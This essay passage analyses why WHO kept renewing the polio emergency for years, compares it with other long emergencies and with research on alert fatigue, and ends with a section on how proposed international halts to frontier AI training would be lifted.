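The committee was publicly uneasy by August 2018. It called an extension beyond four years "an exceptional use of the IHR" and acknowledged that a PHEIC was not originally expected to last so long. Unnamed "stakeholders" were asking whether a permanent declaration would weaken the PHEIC as a tool for other emergencies, and whether the polio declaration was still useful now that international spread had fallen. The committee replied that an eradication programme was a unique case. It nonetheless asked WHO's staff to find out whether other tools could achieve the same results, and to report back in three months.

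Three months later the committee called the questioning "a legitimate debate", but WHO's statement did not mention any findings from the staff. The May 2019 statement, issued when cases were climbing in Pakistan, does not address the subject.

By December 2019 the committee was using a standard sentence, in which it "recognizes the concerns regarding the lengthy duration of the polio PHEIC" and then gives its reason for continuing the emergency. WHO's statements of June 2020, October 2020, February 2021 and November 2021 repeat the wording about duration, but the reasons for continuing changed.

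The committee added to the sentence in early 2022. In WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-First Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022), it also recognised "the importance of exploring alternative IHR measures in the future". It had asked for almost the same thing in 2018, with a deadline of three months.

The committee went furthest in August 2023. According to *WHO* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, it now named the alternative of convening a review committee to advise the Director-General on standing recommendations for polio, and it encouraged further discussion of this. But the committee thought it was too early to end the PHEIC, because the risk that countries would export wild or vaccine-derived virus was still significant and removing the PHEIC "may send the wrong message at a critical juncture in polio eradication".

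There is no public sign that WHO ever convened a polio review committee. The emergency committee met again in December 2023, this time in person, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-seventh Polio IHR Emergency Committee for Polio*. The Director-General was still extending temporary recommendations in 2026.

The conclusion that WHO (2026) published after the January meeting omits the committee's usual remark about the emergency's duration. The committee extends the recommendations and turns directly to whether polio is a pandemic emergency, a question the amended regulations introduced. The emergency was by then more than two and a half times as old as when the committee first called its length exceptional. WHO has not explained the omission. The remark may have dropped out of the template when the new question was added.

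### The wrong message

In 2018 the committee made its fullest argument about the message that ending the PHEIC would send. With few cases and eradication in sight, it saw a danger of "growing global complacency", which ending the PHEIC might increase. It also worried that an "abrupt removal" might reverse gains against international spread. Ravindran reports that the committee's chair, Helen Rees, told journalists that November that the emergency was an important tool for "finishing off the job", and that she hoped it would help ward off fatigue among donors and governments. She also justified the word "extraordinary" by pointing to how close eradication was. Smallpox is the only major human disease to have been eradicated.

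This worry is reasonable, because a health minister with a small budget and many diseases to deal with might well take the end of a global emergency as permission to move money elsewhere. Rees described the emergency as a remedy for fatigue, while its critics suspect it causes fatigue.

The argument for extending the emergency can be made whatever the state of the disease. In February 2018 the committee extended it after cases had fallen to an all-time low, according to KFF's *WHO Releases Statement From 16th IHR Emergency Committee*. In August it warned that low numbers lead to complacency. In November, with Afghan cases almost double those of a year before, it warned that ending the emergency while progress might be reversing would send the wrong message. The situation has also repeatedly been described as critical. The world was "at a critical point" in November 2018, the next three months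 were called critical in November 2021, and August 2023 was called a critical juncture, four months before a target date that the programme missed.

The legal test also does not include how governments might interpret a decision to end the emergency. That is a political question. It may well be wise to consider it, but a committee that relies on it is no longer deciding only whether polio meets the definition.

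In 2018 and 2023 the committee kept the PHEIC in place partly to prevent a loss of effort, but the effort slipped anyway, and wild cases rose sharply in 2019 and again in 2024. Keeping the PHEIC did not prevent these relapses, though they might have been worse without it.

The committee was also more confident in the measures than its evidence justified. In 2018 it wrote that there was "sound evidence" that the temporary recommendations had been important in reducing spread. It cited the two modelling studies of travellers, but neither shows how much of the reduction the measures caused. Even if the evidence were conclusive, it would support vaccinating travellers, which does not require an emergency.

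The two fears are in some tension, because few people would notice the end of an alarm that twelve years had worn out. If ending it would change what governments do, it has kept more of its force than the critics think. Both fears can be partly right, because ending the emergency would attract more attention than extending it for the 40th time. The message would probably matter most in Pakistan, where the press and the government follow each review. There is less to lose among donors, who cut their contributions while the emergency was in force.

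Ending the emergency would once have made a new vaccine's route into use less certain, though the committee did not list this risk among its reasons for renewal. In 2019 the programme was waiting for a new type 2 oral vaccine, designed to be less likely to start outbreaks. The committee supported bringing it into use under WHO's Emergency Use Listing, a fast procedure for unlicensed products that WHO can use during a PHEIC. The risk ended in December 2023, when WHO gave the vaccine its ordinary approval, known as prequalification.

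### How standing recommendations are made

Standing recommendations are the instrument that the committee had in mind in 2023. The regulations lay down how WHO makes them:

1. The Director-General proposes recommendations for a specific, continuing health risk. A state may also propose them, through the Director-General.
2. He convenes a review committee, choosing its members from the same roster that supplies emergency committees. WHO's member states may send representatives, who can speak if the chair agrees but cannot vote.
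3. The review committee gives its advice in a report. Members who disagree may add their own views and reasons, which become part of the report.
4. The Director-General decides, and sends states both the recommendations and the committee's advice.
5. He submits the recommendations to the next World Health Assembly for its consideration. They can take effect before it meets.

This procedure is more open than the one that renews the polio emergency, in which WHO publishes a conclusion without the discussion. It would also bring the matter to the Assembly, which has never had to take a position on the extensions.

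Very little would need to change for travellers. The regulations list the same kinds of measure for both types of recommendation, including vaccination, checks on proof of vaccination and restrictions on people leaving affected areas. WHO could still ask Pakistan, in the same words, to vaccinate the woman flying from Karachi and check her yellow card. States could ignore that request, as they can the current one.

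Three parts of the emergency would be harder to carry over to a new arrangement. WHO could hardly ask heads of government to declare a national emergency after ending the international one. The quarterly review, at which Pakistan has to account for itself, belongs to the emergency committee, so WHO would have to create a similar review. Someone would also have to maintain the country lists, though WHO's staff could do this by applying the 13-month rule.

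### COVID-19 and mpox

WHO first used standing recommendations in 2023, although the regulations had provided for them since 2005. Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May that year and the emergency for mpox, the viral disease formerly called monkeypox, on 11 May.

COVID-19 went from an emergency to standing recommendations in about three months. The regulations allow the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations even after an emergency has ended, to prevent or detect a recurrence, and Tedros did so on the day he ended the COVID-19 emergency. A review committee then met, and on 9 August 2023 he issued standing recommendations, asking every state to keep up surveillance, reporting and vaccination. These were set to expire at the end of April 2025. Standing recommendations for mpox followed later that August, initially for one year.

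WHO therefore had a working example within days of the polio committee's meeting on 16 August 2023. Polio would have been easier in one respect, because the review committee could have started from a list of measures that states had more or less followed for nine years. The polio committee would also have much less reason to fear an "abrupt removal" if one set of recommendations began the day the other ended.

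Mpox is the better test of what happens next, because it became an emergency again. The first emergency began in July 2022, when the virus was spreading in Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men, and lasted less than ten months. In late 2023 scientists identified a new strain in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a different branch of the virus had long circulated. The new strain spread to neighbouring countries the next summer, and Tedros declared a second emergency on 14 August 2024. He ended it on 5 September 2025, after cases and deaths had declined in the worst affected countries, but kept standing recommendations in place.

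Critics argue that WHO ended the mpox emergency in 2023 when the danger to rich countries had passed. Cases had fallen steeply in Europe and the Americas, where governments had vaccine and people at risk had changed their behaviour. Congo had almost no vaccine and tested only a small part of its suspected cases, so its outbreaks added little to the global total. As attention moved on, surveillance weakened, which made cases easier to miss. WHO's 2025 decision to end the emergency declared in 2024 raised similar doubts, since it followed a year of cuts to foreign aid. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, kept its own continental emergency in force.

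The timing fits this argument, and Congo reported a record number of suspected cases in 2023. But the mpox committee had acknowledged Africa's poor data and lack of vaccines and treatments, and concluded that a long-term programme would deal with these long-term problems better than an emergency. The first emergency had not brought vaccine to Congo, so its end is hard to blame for the shortage. The strain behind the second emergency was also new, and might have emerged even if the first emergency had continued.

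Unlike the mpox committee, the polio committee treats long-term problems as a reason to extend the emergency. At each review, it cites weak routine immunization, insecurity and families who refuse the vaccine as grounds for another three months. The mpox committee's reasoning would probably have ended the polio emergency by 2018.

The mpox case shows that WHO can declare an emergency again after ending it. It needed one committee meeting to declare the second mpox emergency, and the first vaccine shipment reached Kinshasa about three weeks later. That suggests a new declaration can prompt governments and donors to act when standing recommendations, in force for the previous year, had not. Other things had changed by then, including Congo's approval of the vaccines a few weeks earlier, so the declaration was only part of the cause.

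Waiting for a second declaration would do more harm with polio, because the virus can circulate undetected for months and a new emergency would tend to begin late. The mpox argument about surveillance also applies here. While the border closures kept Afghanistan's samples from the laboratory, a condition for ending the emergency based only on reported detections would have counted the missing results as progress. Any such condition would need a test of surveillance, like the one that kept Nigeria on the strict list.

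### A higher level of alarm, but no lower one

The 2024 amendments to the regulations added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency, but none below it to which polio could be moved. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four further tests. The disease must have spread widely to and within several states, be exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk is enough for each of these three. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

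The committee ruled this out for polio in January 2026 without going through the tests one by one, but the result is fairly clear. Polio arguably passes the test of geographical spread. It fails the tests on health systems and disruption because a few hundred paralysed children a year, terrible as that is for each family, do not fill hospitals or stop trade.

The new level slightly weakens the old complaint that a permanent polio emergency devalues WHO's strongest alarm, since the PHEIC is no longer the strongest. But it does not help the committee end the emergency. Negotiators considered an intermediate alert for events that deserve international attention without meeting the definition of a PHEIC, but left it out of the final text. The choice for polio is still between a full emergency and standing recommendations, which any state party to the regulations could propose at any time.

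## Whether long emergencies lose their force: evidence from outside polio

The polio record cannot show whether a long emergency loses its force, because every infected country has been covered by the emergency. Other long emergencies allow better comparisons. They suggest that warnings can weaken over time as people stop acting on them, but that officials can keep using legal powers until those powers become part of ordinary government.

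### Three explanations for a fading response

People use the word "fatigue" for at least three things. The first is habituation, the psychologists' term for a response that fades as a signal is repeated. Someone who hears a siren every night eventually sleeps through it, even if every siren is justified. The second is loss of trust after false alarms, when people stop responding because they have learned that the signal is often wrong. The third is mounting cost. Most people can stay at home for a week, but by the third month they may have run out of savings and be unable to obey a warning they still believe.

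These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Where the response should fall most | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Where people have heard the signal most often, accurate or not | A break, or a signal that is different from the usual one |
| False alarms | Where the signal has most often been wrong | A run of accurate warnings |
| Mounting cost | In expensive actions, and among people with little money or time | Help with the cost |

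People may also respond less because the danger has fallen, in which case the emergency has not lost its force. Most studies of fatigue cannot easily rule this out.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The most direct test comes from Ukraine. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the government helped develop a smartphone app that warns people of air attacks in their area. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the connected population, to study more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. It compares people's movement in the ten minutes before each alert with their movement in the half hour after.

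In the first months people moved quickly after an alert, but by July to September they moved much less. They might have found shelter closer by, so the researchers looked at the altitude readings of the phones. These dropped after alerts in March and April, as people went underground, but hardly changed later. More people might also have been staying at home behind two interior walls, as the government had advised. But people who were away from home during the whole alert could not have done this, and their movement after alerts fell over the months by about as much as everybody else's.

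False alarms did not explain the decline either. Van Dijcke and colleagues split the sample by how often recent alerts in the area had been false alarms, and the response faded at a similar rate in both halves. But in the later months, people who had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert responded less than those who had spent little, although the two groups had reacted alike at the start. The researchers call this alert fatigue. It fits habituation, but it could also reflect the growing burden of spending hours in a shelter and losing sleep and working time.

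According to their estimates, people's response to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, or 35–45% of the number recorded. Another 8–15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept reacting as they did in the first months. These figures assume that moving after an alert protected people as well in September as in March, although the fighting had changed by then.

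The government could partly revive the response. On days when it added a nationwide warning based on specific intelligence, for instance around Independence Day, people reacted to alerts about 50% more strongly than they did to similar alerts in the same period. Those warnings were both unusual and credible, so the stronger response fits both habituation and loss of trust as explanations for the decline. People near the front line also reacted more, but even their response had declined by the last months of the study.

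The study covers only seven months of the war. Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that more people now sleep through night attacks or put off going to a shelter. This fits the earlier trend, though a reporter's impression is much weaker evidence than phone data.

### Tornado warnings that are usually wrong

Tornado warnings in the United States are a harder test of the false-alarm explanation, because about three quarters of them are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the harm done by similar tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different shares of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

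This is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded. They inferred from the casualties that people had ignored the warnings. Places with frequent false alarms may also differ from other places in ways they did not account for.

*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states across four surveys and found no such effect. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether that person took protective action. On average, respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say that they took shelter.

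This null result is also some evidence against habituation, since people who had received many warnings were no less responsive than people who had received few. But earlier survey research had found that the actual county false-alarm ratio did predict behaviour, so the survey results conflict with each other as well as with the casualty figures. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. I think the false-alarm effect is probably real for tornadoes but smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and the Ukrainian data show that a response can fade without a false-alarm effect.

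### The terror alert that never went below yellow

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of a terrorist attack, rising from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The national level never fell below yellow. Officials raised it to orange several times in the first years, usually without telling the public what to do differently. From August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners, the level for air travel stayed at orange until the government abolished the scale.

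Under the US colour-coded terrorism alert system, airport passengers in 2010 heard the same threat level announced that they had heard on their last trip. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public had lost confidence in it. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, announced in January 2011 that she would scrap it. That April she replaced it with alerts that describe a particular threat and what people can do about it, and that carry an expiry date.

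The new system shows the limits of expiry dates. Her department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a milder category, the bulletin, for general threats that did not justify an alert. It then published bulletins for several years, often issuing a new one as the old one expired.

The colour-coded terror alerts are weaker evidence of fatigue than their reputation suggests. They rarely asked the public to do anything, so researchers had little behaviour to measure. The government scrapped them because they were uninformative, and they were already vague in the first month.

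### What people did during the COVID-19 pandemic

The largest body of research on fatigue comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments asked billions of people to change their behaviour for months. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone mobility data from 124 countries, covering March to December 2020. It controls for the strictness of the rules, which governments tightened and loosened during that time.

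The researchers had expected a steady decline. Instead, people's avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale five to six months after the first restrictions, but two months later it had recovered slightly, to 0.54 points below the starting level. In the phone data, time spent at home, allowing for the rules in force, fell by 6.8 percentage points and then regained about 0.8. Mask wearing rose throughout and ended almost a point higher.

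Habituation to official advice in general should have affected mask wearing as well as distancing. The difference between them fits better with the explanation that people give up burdensome measures, because wearing a mask is easy and people get used to it, while going without company gets harder every month. If money had been the main problem, people in poor countries and people without work should have given up sooner, but Petherick and colleagues found that they did not. Falling fear of the virus explains part of the pattern, but the decline remained after the researchers allowed for death rates and for how often people searched for information about COVID-19. They had no good data on enforcement. They conclude that several causes probably acted together, possibly including psychological fatigue.

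In countries where people generally trust one another, time at home fell by at most 5.6 points, compared with 9.2 points elsewhere. Trust in public institutions made little difference. The study suggests this is because distancing is worth the trouble only if other people do it too.

Some psychologists objected to the idea of pandemic fatigue. Michie, West and Harvey wrote in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (October 2020) that Britain had not yet seen a decline in compliance that could be interpreted as fatigue. Reicher and Drury went further in *Pandemic fatigue* (2021), citing surveys in which 90% or more of the British public followed most rules most of the time, even in the second lockdown. People overestimate how many others are breaking the rules because they notice a house party and not the neighbours who stayed in. This mistake mattered because people had cited fatigue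 as a reason to delay restrictions in March and October 2020 and to relax them at Christmas.

Reicher and Drury found one real failure. Only about 18% of people in Britain who should have isolated themselves, because they or a contact had the virus, did so fully. Reicher and Drury blamed this on circumstances. During the first lockdown the most deprived people were three times less likely to isolate than the richest but just as willing. In New York, where the city offered hotel rooms, food, money and pet care, as many as 95% complied. The article is an opinion piece, and both men were advising the government at the time. But weariness does not easily explain the difference between Britain and New York, even though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

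These critics and Petherick and colleagues disagree less than it seems. Reicher and Drury describe how many people complied, while Petherick and colleagues describe how compliance changed relative to the rules. A large majority can keep following the rules but a little less carefully each month.

Later studies support both sides. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, based on 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, found that people who felt more weary of the measures reported following them less. In an accompanying experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated the loss of motivation and found that it lowered the intention to comply, though people don't always act on their intentions. A Dutch study, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* (2025), followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for the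 measures rose and fell with the pandemic's severity and the strictness of the rules, while their adherence stayed mostly stable.

People seem to dislike longer lockdowns more than stricter ones. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which a longer lockdown put people off much more than a more extensive one. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* summarizes a Spanish survey of 20,054 people in which adherence fell between April and September 2020. Psychological strain was the best predictor at first, and economic strain mattered more by the end.

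Attention to the rules faded faster than behaviour. UnHerd (2021) reports a British survey in which 50% of people said they had been "very aware" of the rules in the first six months of the pandemic, compared with 29% in late 2021. This decline may not be fatigue, since people who already know the rules have less reason to look them up.

Officials who expected the public to give up quickly were wrong. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) report in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that Britain's public inquiry counts "behavioural fatigue" among the scientific assumptions that later proved incorrect. They are critical of the inquiry and complain that it did not ask why the advisers had accepted the idea. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that people gradually cut back on burdensome measures but can keep up easy ones for a long time.

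### Emergency law that becomes ordinary

A warning works only if somebody pays attention to it, but emergency law can work without public attention. A police officer can use a power of detention as easily in its tenth year as in its first, and public inattention makes the power easier to renew.

In the 1970s a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the earliest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president announces in the 90 days beforehand that it will continue. Congress is also supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

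President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and used it to freeze Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since, partly because it underlies the arrangements for settling financial claims between the two countries.

The act did not reduce the number of emergencies. More than 40 were in force at the start of 2025, and President Trump has declared several since, so there are probably about 50 now. Most impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. Congress did not vote on ending any emergency until 2019, when both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress did not have the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

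Congress expected the yearly deadline in the National Emergencies Act to make presidents justify each emergency. In practice, a president can continue one with a short notice but has to defend a decision to let sanctions lapse. Renewal is therefore the easier choice even when nobody feels strongly about the emergency.

### France and Egypt

France shows how emergency powers can survive the end of an emergency. The government declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks, 13 November 2015. Under a 1955 law, the emergency could last only 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament extended it six times, by between two and about seven months each time, and it ended on 1 November 2017. During the emergency, the police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes without a trial.

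The emergency powers did change. When parliament extended the emergency in May 2016, it left out the power to search homes. It restored that power in July, after an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people.

President Macron had promised to end the emergency, and two days before it expired he signed a law that put versions of its main powers into ordinary legislation. Officials could now close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements to a single municipality and, with a judge's approval, search homes. Parliament had set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, but it postponed the date and in 2021 made them permanent. The new powers are milder than those of 2015, and judges have more control over them. But they no longer depend on a declared emergency, so parliament does not have to renew them.

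Egypt's emergency lasted much longer. The government declared it in October 1981, after the assassination of President Sadat, and let it expire on 31 May 2012, more than a year after protesters forced his successor, Hosni Mubarak, from office. The emergency allowed the police to detain people without charge, and special courts to try them. Parliament renewed it for two or three years at a time. In 2010 the government was promising to use its emergency powers only against terrorism and drug trafficking, in effect admitting that it had used them for other purposes.

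Egypt's 2014 constitution was meant to prevent a repetition by limiting a state of emergency to three months, with one extension of the same length. In April 2017, after bombings at two churches, President Sisi declared a state of emergency. Whenever the six months ran out, his government waited briefly and declared another, and it kept doing so until October 2021. The method resembles the legal argument that would let WHO's polio recommendations outlast their two-Assembly limit by counting every renewal as a new determination. The consequences differ greatly, since Egyptians went to prison under the emergency.

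### States that repeatedly suspend treaty rights

These could be unusual cases, but there are data on many countries for one kind of emergency measure. Several human rights treaties let a state suspend certain rights in a crisis if it notifies the other parties. Lawyers call this derogation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, the government has to name the rights it is suspending, give its reasons and say when the measures will end. It may never suspend the ban on torture.

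*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) collects 586 derogations by 33 states under three such treaties. States derogated in only about 20% of the years from 1977 to 2007 in which they faced an emergency and could have done so. Stable democracies and countries whose courts can overrule the executive were the most likely to derogate. The paper's explanation is that these governments expect voters and judges to challenge them and want to show that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, while dictators have less need to give notice of theirs.

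States that had derogated recently were much more likely to do it again, and the effect faded the longer a state went without a derogation. This could be because a government finds its second emergency easier than its first, or because the same conflict continued. Hafner-Burton and colleagues controlled for the level of political violence, but a yearly score on a ten-point scale cannot capture everything about a civil war.

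They also found that derogations in stable democracies and countries with strong courts were short unless violence was severe. Elsewhere the level of violence made little difference to how long they lasted, which suggests that governments were not using them only for the crisis they had named. Five stable democracies with strong courts still derogated for five or more years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom.

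Peru's short deadline for emergencies led to many more filings, with no sign that it made emergencies shorter. Its constitution limits a state of emergency to 60 days but allows the government to declare another. Peru filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year between 1983 and 1992, and it accounts for 264 of the 586 in the whole collection. Israel filed a single open-ended notice in 1991. Peru had derogations in force in 21 of the years counted and Israel in 17.

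Some governments did restore rights in steps. Turkey suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces in August 1990, lifted the restrictions in some provinces early in 1991, and by May 1992 had restored every suspended right but one. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners.

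Whether rights suffer also depends on the type of government. *Do governments mean business when they derogate* (Neumayer, 2013) found that autocracies violated rights more while their derogations were in force, including rights no state may suspend, but democracies showed no significant increase.

The states that suspended rights under the Covenant because of COVID-19 were not mainly the stable democracies that Hafner-Burton and colleagues would have predicted. Guatemala filed 18 derogations and Peru 17, according to *Pandemic Pass*, a study of these states. The link between democracy and derogation may therefore hold more for wars and terrorism than for epidemics.

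### Where the polio emergency fits

Like the emergency over Iran, the polio emergency persists through repeated renewal. Both come up for a decision at short intervals and are renewed every time, though the reasons change.

The polio emergency's effects depend on attention, so they could weaken if attention fades. WHO has gained no new powers since 2014. Its travel requests have become stricter on paper, but states can still legally ignore them.

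Of the three explanations for a fading response, mounting cost fits polio best. Pakistan's certificate rule for travellers has lasted since June 2014, and it costs the government little now that the staff and vaccine are in place. A vaccination campaign against an outbreak takes money and thousands of workers, and health ministries have been starting these campaigns late. Similarly, mask wearing held up better than distancing in 2020. Habituation is also possible, but the polio data cannot separate its effects from those of the pandemic. False alarms are the least likely explanation, since laboratories have confirmed the virus before every renewal. The nearest equivalent is the series of missed eradication dates, which could teach governments to discount claims that success is close.

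Ministries do have other reasons to delay, including wars, elections and other diseases. This objection is close to the cost explanation, because a ministry can decide that measles is more urgent this month without being tired of polio.

### From people and governments to an international body

Little of the research on individuals transfers directly to WHO and its member states. Ukrainians in some regions heard alerts day after day, while the polio committee has met about once every 14 weeks. A health minister who took office last month has not heard the 45 earlier renewals. Her staff have, and they may have stopped passing them on, but phone data about sheltering cannot show whether an organisation's routine changes in this way.

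The findings about cost apply better to states, because they concern ability. Syria and Equatorial Guinea, the two states that gave WHO no evidence of substantive action on travellers, resemble the people who wanted to isolate but could not afford to. Asking them again every three months was unlikely to help, but money or staff might have. The finding about trust could also apply to states. A government has less reason to pay for checking its travellers if it believes its neighbours are not checking theirs. I know of no study that tests this for polio.

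The research on national emergencies explains WHO's renewals better than it explains their effects. A president has a motive to renew an emergency because renewal lets him keep powers he can use. The Director-General gains very little power from the polio emergency, but like a president, he fears criticism if he ends an emergency and things then go wrong. That fear alone seems enough to keep an emergency in force, so the absence of hardening at WHO is no reason to expect the emergency to end sooner.

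National emergencies also have opponents with the power to end or limit them. British judges struck down a derogation, and French members of parliament removed the search power for two months. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think notices of derogation matter mainly because voters and courts at home read them, and much less because anyone at the United Nations does. No court reviews the polio emergency, and travellers from Karachi cannot vote against the Director-General. The World Health Assembly could object on their behalf, but its members are governments, and most of them have lost nothing by letting the renewals continue.

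## How long proposed AI halts would last, and how they would end

The French state of emergency, the American national emergencies and the polio recommendations all had deadlines that officials kept extending. Most proposals to halt the training of advanced AI systems have no deadline. Their supporters want the halt to last until training can safely resume, but they have written much less about who would decide when it is safe.

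### Why people propose a halt

A company trains an AI model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Frontier training is done at the largest scale and produces the most capable systems. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot reliably predict how it will act in an unfamiliar situation.

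The most detailed case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that companies will build a system far smarter than humans before anyone knows how to give it goals compatible with human survival. They cite a survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, but Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field.

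They also think that one country cannot solve the problem by stopping alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues targets training because a dangerous system can do harm as soon as somebody runs it. If one already existed, governments would have to control every copy in use as well as any new training. The proposal would stop training before any warning sign appears, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability.

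Under other proposals, measures would take effect only after a warning sign. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other scientists recommended "if-then commitments", which take effect when developers find specified dangerous abilities in a system. That November, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, built on this idea in TIME by proposing a treaty under which countries would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control".

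### Why a danger sign has no matching all-clear

An if-then commitment specifies when to stop AI development. Restarting requires different evidence, showing that the danger has passed. Health officials can lift polio measures after enough months without a positive sample, but there is no agreed equivalent measure for AI.

The available tests are a poor guide to when a halt should end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score, and that nobody can foresee every way a system might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says such evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function".

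Luca Righetti points out that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. He suggests tests that would convince politicians and the public that a pause was justified, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon.

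A halt tied to a danger sign is easier to start than to end. At present, the simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, and such a halt begins when that argument has failed. Developers would then have to show that a capable system will not misuse its abilities and that nobody else can misuse them. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that such arguments may eventually need mathematical models and formal proofs, which do not yet exist for frontier systems.

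How long a halt lasts would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators had to keep showing that a system was dangerous, the halt would end when they ran out of convincing evidence, but if developers had to show that it was safe, the halt would continue until they succeeded. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, want developers to carry this burden, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would explain how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can currently do this.

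A halt could also make the proof harder to obtain. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which a halt would prevent anyone from building. Researchers could test their methods on weaker models, but regulators might reasonably doubt that the results would carry over.

Some people think a halt could be short because AI systems could do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do this work might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that people might not be able to trust or control them. This disagreement affects the length of a halt more than any treaty clause does. People who expect automated research to succeed can plan for a halt of a few years or less, while those who doubt it have to plan for decades.

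### Four proposals and their terms

Scholefield and colleagues developed the Existential Risk Observatory's idea into a fuller outline, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, developers using more than a set amount of computing power would need close supervision. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold and examine models during training. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the participating states would ensure that its development paused.

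The 2025 version is narrower than the one in TIME, since it pauses only the model that failed and not all potentially unsafe training. It also assigns the burden of proof in two ways. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the pause applies if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on them. If the institutes could not decide either way, the model would meet neither condition.

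The outline has no rule for disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues expect that only the institute in the developer's own country might be able to run some of the most sensitive tests, and that the others would accept its results. The institute best placed to end a pause could therefore belong to a government that wanted its company to resume development. China, whose participation Scholefield and colleagues consider essential, had no single official institute when they wrote, only several institutions that shared the work.

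MIRI's draft agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, from the day it enters into force, without waiting for a warning sign. Developers had already passed that limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. Smaller runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. If monitoring of an approved run revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agreement's technical body could order a pause "until it deems it safe" to proceed.

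The agreement would have unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it after a years-long record of solving safety problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project. These suggestions appear in the explanation, not in the fifteen articles, so they would not be binding. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the main aim as reducing the risk of extinction "stably and verifiably".

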